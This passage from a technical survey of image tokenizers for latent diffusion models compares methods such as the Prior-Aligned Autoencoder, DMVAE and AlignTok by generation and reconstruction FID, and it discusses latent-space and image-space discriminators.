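| Similarities between all images in a batch | 7.06 |
| Each image's nearest neighbours only | 6.51 |

One vector per image did at least as well as a whole grid, so the layout within an image is unnecessary. Even the last loss gave most of the improvement, though it sets no target positions and only pushes images that are neighbours in DINOv2 to stay neighbours in the code space.

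Experiments with text features also suggest that the arrangement of the images matters more than the shape of the overall distribution. When Ramanana Rahary and colleagues aligned each image's averaged code with the text embedding of its caption, the FID fell from 9.52 to 6.97. When Ye and colleagues used text features as a prior, without linking images to captions, the FID was 26.8, compared with 27.3 for the VAE. This evidence is not conclusive, because the two experiments used different text encoders and the captions in the first largely repeated the class name.

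### The Prior-Aligned Autoencoder

*What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?* (Yue, Hu and colleagues, 2026) targets three properties of the codes rather than their overall distribution. Positions within the same object should have similar codes, small changes to a code should cause small changes in the decoded image, and images of the same class should have nearby codes. The paper's tokenizer, the Prior-Aligned Autoencoder (PAE), also starts from frozen DINOv2 features, adds pixel detail through a second network, and compresses the result.

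It has one loss for each property. The first makes the similarities between positions in an image match those in DINOv2. The second perturbs each code by a medium and a large amount in the same direction, decodes both versions, and trains the medium version to look like the unperturbed reconstruction and the large version to look like the medium one. The third aligns the codes with compressed DINOv2 features, position by position and on average over the image.

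The second loss addresses holes directly. PAE rescales its codes to lie on a sphere, and the large perturbation can turn a code by up to 85 degrees. Two random points on such a sphere are about 90 degrees apart, so the decoder trains on points far from the codes of real images. Cífka and colleagues had used noise on a sphere similarly for text.

Each loss lowered the generation FID substantially on its own, from 7.18 to between 2.53 and 2.74, and the perturbation loss did best. All three together gave 1.86. In a second comparison, Yue and colleagues tested generic penalties on the same tokenizer:

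| Penalty on the codes | Generation FID |
|---|---|
| None | 7.79 |
| Weak KL | 5.17 |
| Loss of a small diffusion model | 4.22 |
| The three targeted losses | 1.80 |

Generic penalties helped, but much less. The experiment is not conclusive evidence against distribution matching, because it did not test a discriminator, a kernel penalty or score matching with a DINO prior. The diffusion loss is closer to the method that trains codes to be easy for a student than to DMVAE.

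Yue and colleagues also report that measures of their three properties track the generation FID closely. They varied each property by changing the weight of the loss designed for it, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of the property from other effects of the loss.

The next table compares the approaches, all with 675-million-parameter generators and no guidance. VA-VAE is an earlier tokenizer that aligns each position with DINOv2, and RAE uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder and trains only a decoder.

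| Tokenizer | What the method holds fixed | Reconstruction FID | PSNR | FID after 64 epochs | FID after 800 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAE | the whole encoder | 0.57 | 18.9 | – | 1.87 |
| VA-VAE | code near the DINOv2 feature at its position | 0.28 | 27.6 | 5.14 | 2.17 |
| AlignTok | code near its own starting value | 0.26 | 25.8 | 3.71 | 2.04 |
| DMVAE | distribution of the codes | 0.64 | 21.5 | 3.22 | 1.64 |
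| PAE | three local and semantic properties | 0.26 | – | 1.80 (80 epochs) | 1.43 |

DMVAE generates better images than AlignTok but has about 2.7 times its squared pixel error. This is surprising because matching only the distribution is a looser constraint and should leave the encoder more freedom to reconstruct. DMVAE's strong weight and sharpened target may explain the loss of detail. PAE has the lowest generation FIDs in the table and ties with AlignTok for the lowest reconstruction FID. With guidance, its generation FID falls to 1.03 after 800 epochs. Yue and colleagues did not include DMVAE in their comparison, so the two results come from different papers with their own sampling settings.

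Researchers still disagree about what makes codes easy to generate. In *Structured State-Space Regularization for Generation-Friendly Image Tokenization*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) list several explanations from earlier work, including how codes respond when the image is rescaled or rotated and how many Gaussians it takes to approximate their distribution. They add another explanation, which is how codes separate coarse from fine detail. Their penalty, which uses neither a prior nor a discriminator, trains the encoder so that blurring an image changes its code by a fixed linear rule. It improved the tokenizers they tested with little loss of reconstruction quality.

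### Codes made of discrete tokens

Some generators predict codes as a sequence of tokens, each an entry in a fixed codebook, as a language model predicts words. The gradient of a discriminator or a kernel penalty can't pass through the choice of an entry. Zheng and colleagues adapted the score difference to this case. One autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the previous ones, tracks the tokenizer's current tokens, and another serves as the prior. The difference between their log probabilities for each possible token replaces the difference of scores. If the first model gives a token a higher probability than the prior does, the update pushes the encoder away from that token. The update treats the hard choice as smooth so that the gradient can reach the encoder.

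On ImageNet, adding this term to an otherwise identical tokenizer lowered the generation FID from 6.32 to 5.42 but raised the reconstruction FID from 2.05 to 2.35. Each figure comes from a single run.

The prior changes during training because both autoregressive models train on the tokenizer's current tokens. If both modelled those tokens perfectly, they would agree and the signal would vanish. The method therefore works only while the models differ in which sequences they learn easily. Zheng and colleagues' design requires the prior to have a stronger bias towards sequences that are predictable from left to right than the current tokens have.

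### Where the discriminator went

Discriminators remain common in these tokenizers, but they are applied to images rather than latent codes. DMVAE, AlignTok and PAE all include an adversarial loss on reconstructions to keep them sharp. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) trains a tokenizer with discrete codes against a discriminator that takes only pixel values. Discriminators that compare codes with a Gaussian are still used in other fields, as in the seismic work of Roy and colleagues in October 2026.

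Adversarial training in latent space does exist for image generation, but it leaves the encoder alone. In the system of Jun, Ko and Kang (2026), in *Latent Diffusion-GAN*, the generator is the diffusion model and the discriminator is the tokenizer itself, run backwards. It decodes a code, encodes the result and measures the error

(1/d) ‖z − Enc(Dec(z))‖²,

where d is the number of dimensions of the code. Training lowers this error for noisy codes of real images and raises it for the diffusion model's outputs, while the diffusion model tries to lower it. The encoder stays frozen, so the codes of real images never move.

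Two other systems from late 2026 use an image discriminator to address the original problem, which is that a decoder trains on one set of codes but receives another during generation. In *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images* (2026), the decoder also trains on mixtures of two images' codes. A mixture has no correct output, so a reconstruction loss cannot be used, but a discriminator can still score whether the decoded image looks natural. In 2018, Rosca and colleagues found that a discriminator on images decoded from prior samples improved an adversarial autoencoder.

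A diffusion model may not exactly reproduce the distribution of its training codes, so the decoder generally receives a different distribution of codes from the one it trained on. To address this, *Latent Prior GANs* (2026) freezes the diffusion model and fine-tunes the decoder on generated codes against a discriminator. This adapts the decoder to the generated codes, whereas the adversarial autoencoder matched the codes to the distribution that the decoder would later receive.
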